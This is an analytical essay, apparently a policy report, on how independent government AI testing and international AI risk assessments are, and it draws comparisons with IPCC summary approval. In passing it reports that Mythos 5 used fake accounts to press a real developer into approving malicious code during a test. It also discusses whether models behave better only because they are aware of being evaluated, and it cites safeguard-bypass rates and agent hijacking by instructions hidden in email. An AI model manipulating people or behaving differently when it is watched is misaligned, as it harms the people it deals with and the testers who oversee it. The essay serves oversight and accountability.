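On 16 June 2026, a week after the release, a member of the House of Lords pointed out that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The member asked whether voluntary cooperation was now "wholly insufficient" and whether the government would give the institute a legal power to delay or prevent a launch.

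The minister didn't offer one. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), the minister replied that the institute had tested the models and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. The minister said basic precautions would make many of the new capabilities less effective, and that the government would continue to rely on the bodies that oversee each sector for regulation.

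There are reasonable arguments for this position. The results were provisional, the longest attacks had failed, and probably no safeguard is perfect. If UK AISI could stop a launch, developers might show it as little as possible. Anthropic's 2025 account, by contrast, describes daily contact with government testers during critical periods and a redesign of its safeguards after the testers broke them. But a bank regulator can only tell banks to use a model carefully. It can't fix a weakness in the model, and although UK AISI found the weakness, it couldn't require Anthropic to fix it before release.

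### American agreements and the British gap

In May 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. ABC17 News reported that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

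The Commerce Department renegotiated CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. A new administration can therefore change the terms of access without asking Congress. Governments should publish such agreements in full, because readers of a test report need to know whether the company could have delayed or vetoed it.

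Taking part is officially voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the White House was influencing which companies got new models early. That influence affected Britain on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 after giving it only to American testers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

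British officials had reason to worry about being excluded from pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. As eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out, UK AISI could still test a model after launch but would miss the period when the developer can most easily change the safeguards.

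Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The White House also wanted to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). That aim is sensible for a model that can find flaws in software, but both companies had released new models on 22 September, so even a short American review could use up the time the British testers needed.

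The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

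UK AISI therefore depends on the American government as well as on American companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should do more work that doesn't need early access, such as research on tracing the actions of AI agents. This would make the institute less vulnerable, but ministers still wouldn't know what the next model can do before the public gets it.

### Fear of losing access

Suppose a government tester finds a weakness two days before a launch and isn't sure how serious it is. The tester could honestly call it either "serious" or "preliminary". Calling it serious may delay the launch and annoy the company, which will decide in three months whether to share its next model. A tester who chooses "preliminary" may not even notice the pressure to do so.

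In the same Lords debate, the minister said that UK AISI was "very well respected by developers" and that this was why it had early access to their models. The minister meant this as praise, but it also implies that an institute could lose that access if developers stopped respecting it.

However, developers don't always want a lenient tester. A company would usually rather learn about a weakness from UK AISI than from a criminal's attack, and it gains little from a tester who never finds anything. The company's and the institute's interests are more likely to conflict over what the public is told, or over a conclusion that the company should not release the model. An institute could therefore be very thorough in its private work with a developer but understate its concerns in what it publishes.

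Some evidence suggests that UK AISI did not soften its findings. It let an embarrassing result about Fable 5 appear on the day of the model's release, and it openly disagreed with Anthropic in October 2026, the month it regained access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and the company agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. If awareness was the reason, the improvement might not last outside the test. The institute would probably have avoided that question if it had been desperate to please Anthropic.

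These cases don't settle the matter, because outsiders can't see what testers chose to leave out. The Cabinet Office's mild reply about Mythos 5.1 is also weak evidence, since press officers wrote it and they tend to use mild language whatever the subject. Open-weight models could provide a better check, because anyone can download and run them, so testers have no access to lose. If UK AISI described weaknesses in open-weight models much more harshly than similar weaknesses in Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, fear of losing access would be a plausible explanation.

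### Developers' evidence in synthesis reports

Synthesis reports also rely on developers' evidence. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the report's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their examples include benchmark scores and estimated doubling times for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

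The objection is fair, but it lumps together different kinds of evidence. The best-known estimate of the doubling time comes from METR, a research non-profit that chooses its own methods, though it relies on developers for early access to some models. That is better evidence than a company's score for its own product. The panel also had little choice but to use evidence from developers, because a report without it would contain almost nothing about the newest models. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence, not to leave out everything from developers.

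It could start by grading each important claim by origin:

| Origin of the evidence | Who decides what to publish | What a panel should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests its own model | The developer | How many tests did it run, and how many did it report? |
| An outside tester's results appear in the developer's report | The developer, perhaps with the tester's agreement | Did the tester approve the wording? |
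| An outside tester with special access writes its own report | The tester, within its agreement | Could the company delay or cut anything? |
| An outside tester uses the public version | The tester | Did filters block or redirect any prompts? |
| A second laboratory repeats the test | The second laboratory | Did both use the same version of the model? |

The grade should also consider what the developer gains from a claim. A reader can give more weight to Anthropic's reports that one of its models behaved badly than to its statement that its safeguards are very hard to break. Even an admission may benefit the developer, since reporting a frightening capability can help advertise the model.

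Researchers have begun to evaluate developers' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open the documents are and how far an outsider could verify them, but it does not test the models. A panel also needs to record which version of a document it read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists corrections that the company made two days after publication, including to the labels on several charts.

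A panel can also ask for the raw results, and the flu drug Tamiflu shows why. In 2003, an influential analysis funded by the drug's maker, Roche, suggested that Tamiflu prevented complications, and governments bought large stockpiles. Roche had not published most of the trials behind the analysis. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, began asking for the full reports in 2009 and received them in 2013. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

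AI developers' summaries can be just as hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, attacks on Fable 5's safeguards succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The company added that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks. With transcripts of the attempts, a panel could see which attacks had worked and recalculate the figure without the simple tasks. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to publish transcripts that would help attackers, but it could show them to a few of the panel's scientists or let UK AISI check them on the panel's behalf.

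Replication is the most convincing check but the hardest to arrange. The UN Panel has no laboratory, so it would have to commission a university or government institute, which would need the same access as the original testers. The second laboratory would also have to work quickly, because developers often change or withdraw models within months. A panel that can commission only a few replications should choose the findings its conclusions most depend on and ask the developer to keep the tested version available until the work is done.

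### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators inside their companies. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators are to have "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. An evaluator who works at a company for a year could see failed experiments and models that the company never releases, which a two-day test would miss.

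Disputes over publishing the evaluators' findings began almost immediately. Kalkar and colleagues see these disputes as a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also cite doubts about whether the evaluators will get enough time and information, and think evaluation still takes place on the companies' terms. Companies have reason to be careful, because a report could reveal a trade secret or help someone misuse a model. But if a company can cut anything it considers sensitive, readers can't tell whether it removed instructions that would help an attacker or a conclusion that would damage the company.

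A narrower right would deal with most of this. The company would have, say, two weeks to ask the evaluator to remove specified kinds of technical detail, and the evaluator would mark each cut. The company could not remove the conclusion or postpone the report indefinitely.

American nuclear power plants have had government inspectors on site since the late 1970s. Federal rules require a plant to give these inspectors rent-free offices and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is very close to what the AI companies promised. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the inspectors, limits how many years they stay at one plant and publishes their reports. Inspectors can still enter the plant after writing something unwelcome. Before a government panel relies on an evaluator inside an AI company, it should find out who employs that person and who can end the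 arrangement.

### A legal right of access

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to demand documents and model access from developers of general-purpose models, while UK AISI has to ask for them. If the documents are not enough to check compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the EU's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model for this, including its source code, but must give its reasons and a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

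The main advantage of compulsory access is that the Commission's experts can publish a harsh finding and still examine the next model. Voluntary access may still produce better tests, because a cooperative company may explain a strange result or mention a weakness that nobody asked about, whereas a company under a legal order may answer through its lawyers and supply only what the order requires. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so an investigation may start months after the public begins using a model.

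A right of access is also of limited use to inspectors who don't know what to ask for. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI law could similarly require developers to tell the regulator about their most capable internal models, including those they don't plan to sell.

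American legislators are trying to obtain access through outside auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official recognition as evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. If developers can choose their own auditors, they may look for lenient ones, as the factories in Gujarat did.

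British or European law could not fully solve the problem that arose in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models. That was only a request, which a company could decline by citing a foreign legal duty. But if the US government ordered a company to withhold a model that the European Commission had demanded, the company would have to defy one of them, and its offices, staff and data centres are mostly in the United States.

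## Government review of the text

Governments usually see a draft of the assessment, which lets officials correct mistakes about laws and technical terms. But officials can also ask the authors to tone down a finding, and how likely they are to succeed depends on the kind of review.

Suppose a draft says that current safeguards "do not reliably stop" frontier models from helping with cyberattacks, and a ministry would prefer "do not always stop". In the weakest form of review, the authors can accept or ignore the request, and nobody outside will know that the ministry made it. If the authors must publish each comment with a reply, they can still refuse, but they need a reason they can defend in public, and the ministry has to make its request under its own name. If the government has a veto, the authors can publish the sentence only in a form the ministry accepts.

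A veto is most harmful when officials use it in private. Philip Cooney, a former oil-industry lobbyist on the White House staff, and his colleagues made at least 294 edits to a 2003 plan for American climate research, a congressional committee later found. The edits exaggerated the uncertainties or played down the human role in warming. The public learned about such edits from leaked drafts in 2005. At the IPCC, by contrast, a government that wants to change a sentence must argue for it in front of the scientists and more than a hundred other governments.

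### How the IPCC approves a summary

The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on all its drafts and gives governments a veto only over the short summary for policymakers, which is the part most politicians read. Under IPCC (2013) procedures, outside experts first review the draft chapters, normally for eight weeks. The authors then revise the chapters and send them to governments and experts for a second review of at least eight weeks. Each government must submit one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors for each chapter check how the authors deal with the comments. According to the IPCC (2024) guidance for review editors, the authors keep responsibility for the final text, but the editors must make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreements that remain.

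The scientists who lead the working group prepare the summary at the same time as the chapters, and governments comment on it in writing. Delegates and authors then meet for about a week. The chair shows a sentence on a screen, delegates object or suggest other wording, and the authors explain what the evidence supports and offer alternatives. If the argument drags on, a smaller group tries to settle it separately. The session moves on when nobody objects. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted, and after a long search for another adjective, the delegates agreed on "discernible".

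Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without going through them line by line. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), acceptance means that the chapters present a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. Apart from minor editing, the authors may then change a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes. This seems backwards, since a summary should follow the chapters, and it has caused controversy. In 1996 critics accused the climate scientist Benjamin Santer of tampering with a chapter he had revised after the Madrid meeting, although the IPCC had asked for the revision.

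The scientists can refuse inaccurate wording, but this power comes more from practice than from an explicit rule. The IPCC's procedures state only that the lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. However, the summary must be consistent with the chapters to be approved, so a delegate who wants a false sentence has to persuade the people who wrote the chapters to accept it. The governments' veto is also partly a custom. The IPCC's principles allow a session to approve a text and record one country's differing view, but delegates nearly always look for wording that everyone can accept.

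When governments approve a summary line by line, the authors can keep a false sentence out, but a government can block a true one. The process therefore protects readers much better against errors than against omissions.

### The missing figures of 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on ways to limit climate change. Figures in the draft showed greenhouse gas emissions by region or by country income group. Several developing countries objected to the income groups. The 1992 climate treaty gives a list of mostly rich countries stronger duties than the rest, and governments were negotiating over whether the next agreement, due in Paris in 2015, would keep that division. The figures showed emissions growing fast in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China and Brazil, and other governments could have used this to demand more from them.

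The delegates could not agree, and the figures were dropped from the summary. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three lost figures and ten lost figure panels. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained to the organisers that governments had rejected any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions. He suggested that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them.

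The countries that objected had a serious point. A chart of emissions growth since 2000 draws attention to China, while a chart of total emissions since 1850 draws attention to the United States and Europe. Both can be accurate, and choosing between them involves a judgement about who should do more. Navroz Dubash, who helped write the report, argued with two colleagues that scientists should work through such choices with governments rather than try to insulate themselves from politics. But the session could have addressed concerns about a one-sided chart by including both, and it included neither. The figures remained in the longer report, where specialists could find them but few ministers would look.

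An AI assessment could easily run into the same dispute. A chart that grouped serious incidents by the developer's home country would place most of them under the United States and China, whose delegates might prefer to group them by the country where someone misused the model.

### What approval usually changes

The Berlin meeting was unusual. Mach and colleagues compared the draft that governments received with the final text for all eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. The mitigation summary from Berlin lost its figures, but its word count still rose by 27%.

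The researchers also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was 0.33 for the Berlin summary and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change, which had also gone through a particularly tense session. For the other six it was between 0.07 and 0.17. Heavy cutting was uncommon, and it happened where governments were in open conflict. The researchers can't tell whether the tension caused the cuts, or whether the authors' heavy rewriting before the session gave delegates too much to absorb and caused the tension.

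They then examined one summary, the 2014 text on impacts, and classified each of its 886 changes under up to two purposes. The summary's writers made 598 of the changes before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 were made during it. The earlier changes were mostly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance made up 6% of the purposes before the session and 15% during it, while scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%. Delegates often wanted more examples or a plainer explanation of what a finding implied.

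Politically sensitive findings often got more space. A passage on the apparent slowdown in warming after 1998, which journalists had discussed before the session, grew from 54 words to 128. One on the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit, grew from 145 to 275. *Changing climate change*, a study of the carbon budget, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage in 2013 and that it was the last part of the summary to win approval. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared the chapter with it in mind.

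Preparation didn't always help. The drafts of two of the 2014 summaries each contained a box of information relevant to the climate treaty's central aim, preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. Governments approved one box after a long discussion, in which it grew by a third, but deleted the other. Mach and colleagues think such differences depend a lot on how the scientific chairs run a session.

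Their study has two weaknesses as a defence of approval. A word count can't distinguish a useful explanation from a paragraph of caveats that obscures the finding. The researchers also judged the purpose of each change themselves, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary they examined most closely. Field called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Insiders knew why people had asked for each change, which outsiders could hardly have worked out, but they may also have classified a political change as a clarification. Their findings about the lost figures and text are more convincing, because people who admire the process had no reason to exaggerate those losses.

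### Political filtering or the price of acceptance

One reading of this evidence is that governments filter the science. In 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary that concluded the sixth assessment. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how large emitters and fossil-fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. The article relied on the only outlet allowed to observe the session, a reporting service run by the research institute IISD. IISD noted that no single delegation had dominated. But the meeting ended 49 hours late, which favored governments that could afford large delegations and new flights home.

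Alternatively, these losses may be necessary for governments to accept the result. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how approval makes member states active participants and gives them a sense of ownership of the summary. A delegate who has spent an hour arguing over a sentence can't credibly claim later to have been unaware of it. Negotiators can also cite the summary to one another without first having to agree on the facts. If approval removes a few awkward figures but gets every government to accept the rest, it may be worthwhile.

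What governments give in return for the power to approve IPCC summaries is hard to measure, because there is no comparable set of summaries published without their approval. One episode suggests that they can give rather little. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. That December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. The American government had already declared that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

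How much content a report loses in government approval also depends on its subject. The 2013 summary on the physics of climate change kept its most disputed finding, while the summary on mitigation lost its comparison of countries. Much of AI risk assessment is more like the mitigation summary, since an account of unsafe models or weak safeguards usually points to particular companies and the governments that host them. Approval would probably remove more from an AI report than it did from the physics summary, and it would also add months to the schedule.

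### Pressure on British researchers

For most research that governments commission, a civil servant reads the draft and calls the researcher, without any international meeting. In *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group and Page (2014) asked British academics how often such contacts turned into pressure. The group, a professor and students at the London School of Economics, collected 215 evaluations of government policies published from 2005 onwards. It wrote to 357 academics who had worked on these or similar studies, and 204 (57%) replied.

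About half the respondents had been asked for substantial changes to their draft, meaning changes that affected how readers would interpret a finding or how much weight they would give it. A third had been asked for one or two such changes and 19% for more. Some officials wanted a more flattering phrase, and others wanted whole results removed. One researcher described an official who had demanded a calculation four days before the final report was due, expecting it to show the programme in a good light. When it didn't, the department emailed and phoned four or five times a day asking for its removal. The figures were eventually removed from the executive summary.

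Of the 89 researchers who described their response to such requests, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% made none. Several said they accepted cosmetic changes but rejected wording that would have contradicted the data. The compromises seem to have done little to improve the government's image, since 52% of the resulting reports broadly supported the policy, compared with 46% of those where officials had requested nothing. Only two of the 13 reports in which researchers made the requested changes were supportive. This odd result may be due to chance, or officials may have pressed hardest where the findings were least favourable.

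The researchers felt less pressure while the work was under way. Only 17% thought they had too much contact with officials, and 73% thought the amount was right. Respondents often got on well with the officials who managed research, and some of these officials protected them from the officials responsible for the policy. Respondents had less faith in politicians, and only 4% agreed that ministers were prepared to act on research that contradicted the ministers' own views.

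The strongest pattern concerned who set the research questions at the start of a project. When the researchers had devised their own questions, 23% of the reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when the government had set them and 57% when the two sides had worked on them together. One respondent had not been allowed to compare the government's scheme with a realistic control group, and thought the answer was "not worth having". The LSE GV314 Group concluded that governments influence results much more effectively by specifying the research than by editing the draft.

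That conclusion needs some caution, because governments may specify the questions most closely for programmes they already have good reason to think are working, in which case the questions wouldn't explain the favourable reports. The researchers were also describing their own conduct, and academics want to appear independent even when they aren't. Consultants did not answer the group's early approaches, so the survey covers only academics, who have a university job to fall back on. If the conclusion is broadly right, a rule that keeps officials away from an AI report's text will achieve little when the same officials have already set its questions.

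### Comments and dissent in the International AI Safety Report

Governments have no veto over the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio and colleagues, the government-nominated advisers for the 2026 edition gave "technical feedback only", which the independent writers were free to reject.

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Chair makes the final decision on the text, but advisers who still object to the nearly final version can have their view noted in the report. The Irish adviser did this in the interim edition of May 2024, objecting that the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Readers could see the objection and judge the text for themselves, whereas at the IPCC a determined delegate might have refused to approve the text until the authors changed it.

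The rule gives government nominees a right of dissent but does not mention the writers, who may disagree with one another or with the Chair. It also applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the government was supposed to review the procedures before any further edition. The British notice *International AI Safety Report*, last updated in July 2025, still describes the option of noting dissenting views, but that update changed only the list of advisers. A future Chair and an unhappy government could reasonably disagree about whether the old rules still apply.

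The 2026 edition lists advisers from 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN, but none from the United States. The Commerce Department had backed the 2025 edition, and an American was still among the advisers in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to put its name to the final version. It is unclear whether the administration disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from another international project, as it had from several others that January.

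Even the countries that named advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* have not endorsed its findings. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its Chair or of the governments that supported it. Naming an adviser is a much weaker commitment than approving a summary sentence by sentence. The organisers have tried to partly compensate by asking the advisers to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the list of members in the report's notice.

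The American withdrawal shows both an advantage and a drawback of not requiring governments to approve the text line by line. Under line-by-line approval, the United States could have demanded changes in exchange for its consent, and other governments might have agreed in order to keep the country with most of the leading AI companies involved. Under the existing rules it could only leave, and the report came out anyway. But an American official who dislikes a finding can now correctly point out that the United States never agreed to it.

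### The UN Panel's unsettled rules

The UN Panel's findings also do not need government approval and are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations FAQ. However, the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that governments created the panel without settling its working methods, including how its 40 members should resolve disagreements.

When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026, one delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In June, the UN's FAQ still gave no procedure for handling disagreement. The safeguards of independence it listed were that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. In July, after the preliminary report appeared,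 Tucker and colleagues still asked the panel to explain what counted as consensus and what happened to minority views.

The preliminary report dealt with disagreement in a general statement that "no member endorses every point". This is honest, and it protects a member who doubts one paragraph from having to defend it, but it doesn't show readers how many members disagree with a particular claim. If 39 members accept that AI agents could escape human control within a few years and one doesn't, a minister should take the claim more seriously than if the panel is split 21 to 19, yet the same statement would fit both cases.

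Tucker and colleagues criticize the report for smoothing over such differences, even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want the report to present competing views with the grounds for each, and to use calibrated language, in which certain words stand for a stated level of confidence. IPCC authors, for example, assess both how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, which helps a minister distinguish a well-supported but disputed finding from a widely accepted one with weak evidence.

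The smoothing may have innocent causes. The panel had less than five months to write its first report, and describing a disagreement fairly takes longer than writing a vague sentence that covers it. Some members may also prefer not to disagree publicly with a position their government or employer supports. The panel could report how many members disagree, and why, without naming them. Readers would then know that a dispute existed, though they would find it harder to check whether the dissenters had an interest in the matter.

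Governments could still ask for more control in return for taking the panel's findings seriously. In 2025, to encourage political support, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed an Advisory Council that could change the report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. The council would approve the final text by the same majority if it couldn't reach consensus. This rule would prevent a few members from removing a figure, which a few governments did in Berlin. But two-thirds of the council could delete or rewrite a finding that all 40 scientists supported, unless the scientists could reject amendments that the evidence contradicted.

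## Deciding what is published and when

A government that can't change a finding may still decide whether to publish it. Suppose a testing institute examines five domestic and five foreign models and finds two unsafe ones in each group. If ministers publish all five reports on foreign models but only the three reassuring reports on domestic ones, readers will think that 40% of the foreign models are unsafe and none of the domestic ones are. Rules that protect the text of reports don't prevent this, because the published reports are true and the scientists wrote them freely. The bias comes from withholding the other two.

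Research on medicines shows how large this effect can be. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration and looked for them in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when about half had. Turner's team could measure the bias because the agency had a list of all the trials, but the public has no such list of the AI models that governments have tested.

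### The halt at CAISI

The American testing centre at first published results on American models. It and UK AISI published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The Claude report included a finding unfavourable to Anthropic, that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

After the centre became CAISI in June 2025, its public reports turned to Chinese models. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that September and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. President Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 had directed it to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". For American models, the plan called for security tests in partnership with the developers but included no similar instruction to publish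 them.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Developers may give the government early access to their most capable models, but they need no licence to release them, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and assigned it to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

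A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

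Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He also praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

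Three weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The White House had not yet finished its framework for testing American models. It announced the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Either the pause never covered Chinese models, or someone made an exception for them.

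### CAISI's record by country

The following table combines the two joint reports of 2024 with the later assessments of particular models on NIST's news pages:

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Joint with UK AISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | No |
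| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
| *June 2026* | *Reported halt* | | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Yes |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | No |

Before the halt, CAISI had published two reports on American developers' models and two on Chinese ones. Since then it has published three on Chinese models and none on American ones. But the halt can't explain most of this pattern, because CAISI had published its last report on an American model 18 months before the halt. Outsiders also don't know the results of most of its 40 or more evaluations.

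There are innocent explanations. The Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can download them without anyone's permission, and a hostile government could run the same tests. The leading American models are mostly closed, and CAISI tests them under agreements with the developers, which may limit what it can publish. A fairer comparison would be with American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's list has no separate assessment of one. That omission counts slightly against CAISI, although it may have thought the stronger Chinese models mattered more.

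Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, says CAISI has also held back findings that would embarrass China. In August, Khanna (2026) criticised the centre's "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation", a subject close to what CAISI was supposed to study under the action plan. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered this subject, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it. An administration that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had reason to include one. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain the blocked reports by 1 September, and to say why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

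The administration was also open about some of its worries about American models. In June it openly restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a way around the model's safeguards, and it limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes.

The record therefore supports the charge that CAISI's public reports have been selective by nationality since 2025, but there is no evidence that officials suppressed a particular damaging result about an American model. The effect is still much the same for someone choosing between models, who can find a government report on the weak safeguards of a Chinese model but has to rely on American companies and UK AISI for the equivalent on American ones.

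Twelve days after CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, Anthropic's researchers published their own, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In their simulated tests, simple attacks got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Both results may be correct, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours that June. A public CAISI report on both companies' models would have been much more useful to readers than a comparison by one of them.

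### What the GLM-5.2 assessment found

Selective release would be worse if the published reports were also slanted, and the GLM-5.2 report is detailed enough to check for this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

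One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack for no stated reason. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

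Some of the findings favoured Z.ai. None of the publicly known methods for hijacking an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email, worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood CAISI's automated attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than the closed American ones.

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

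p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

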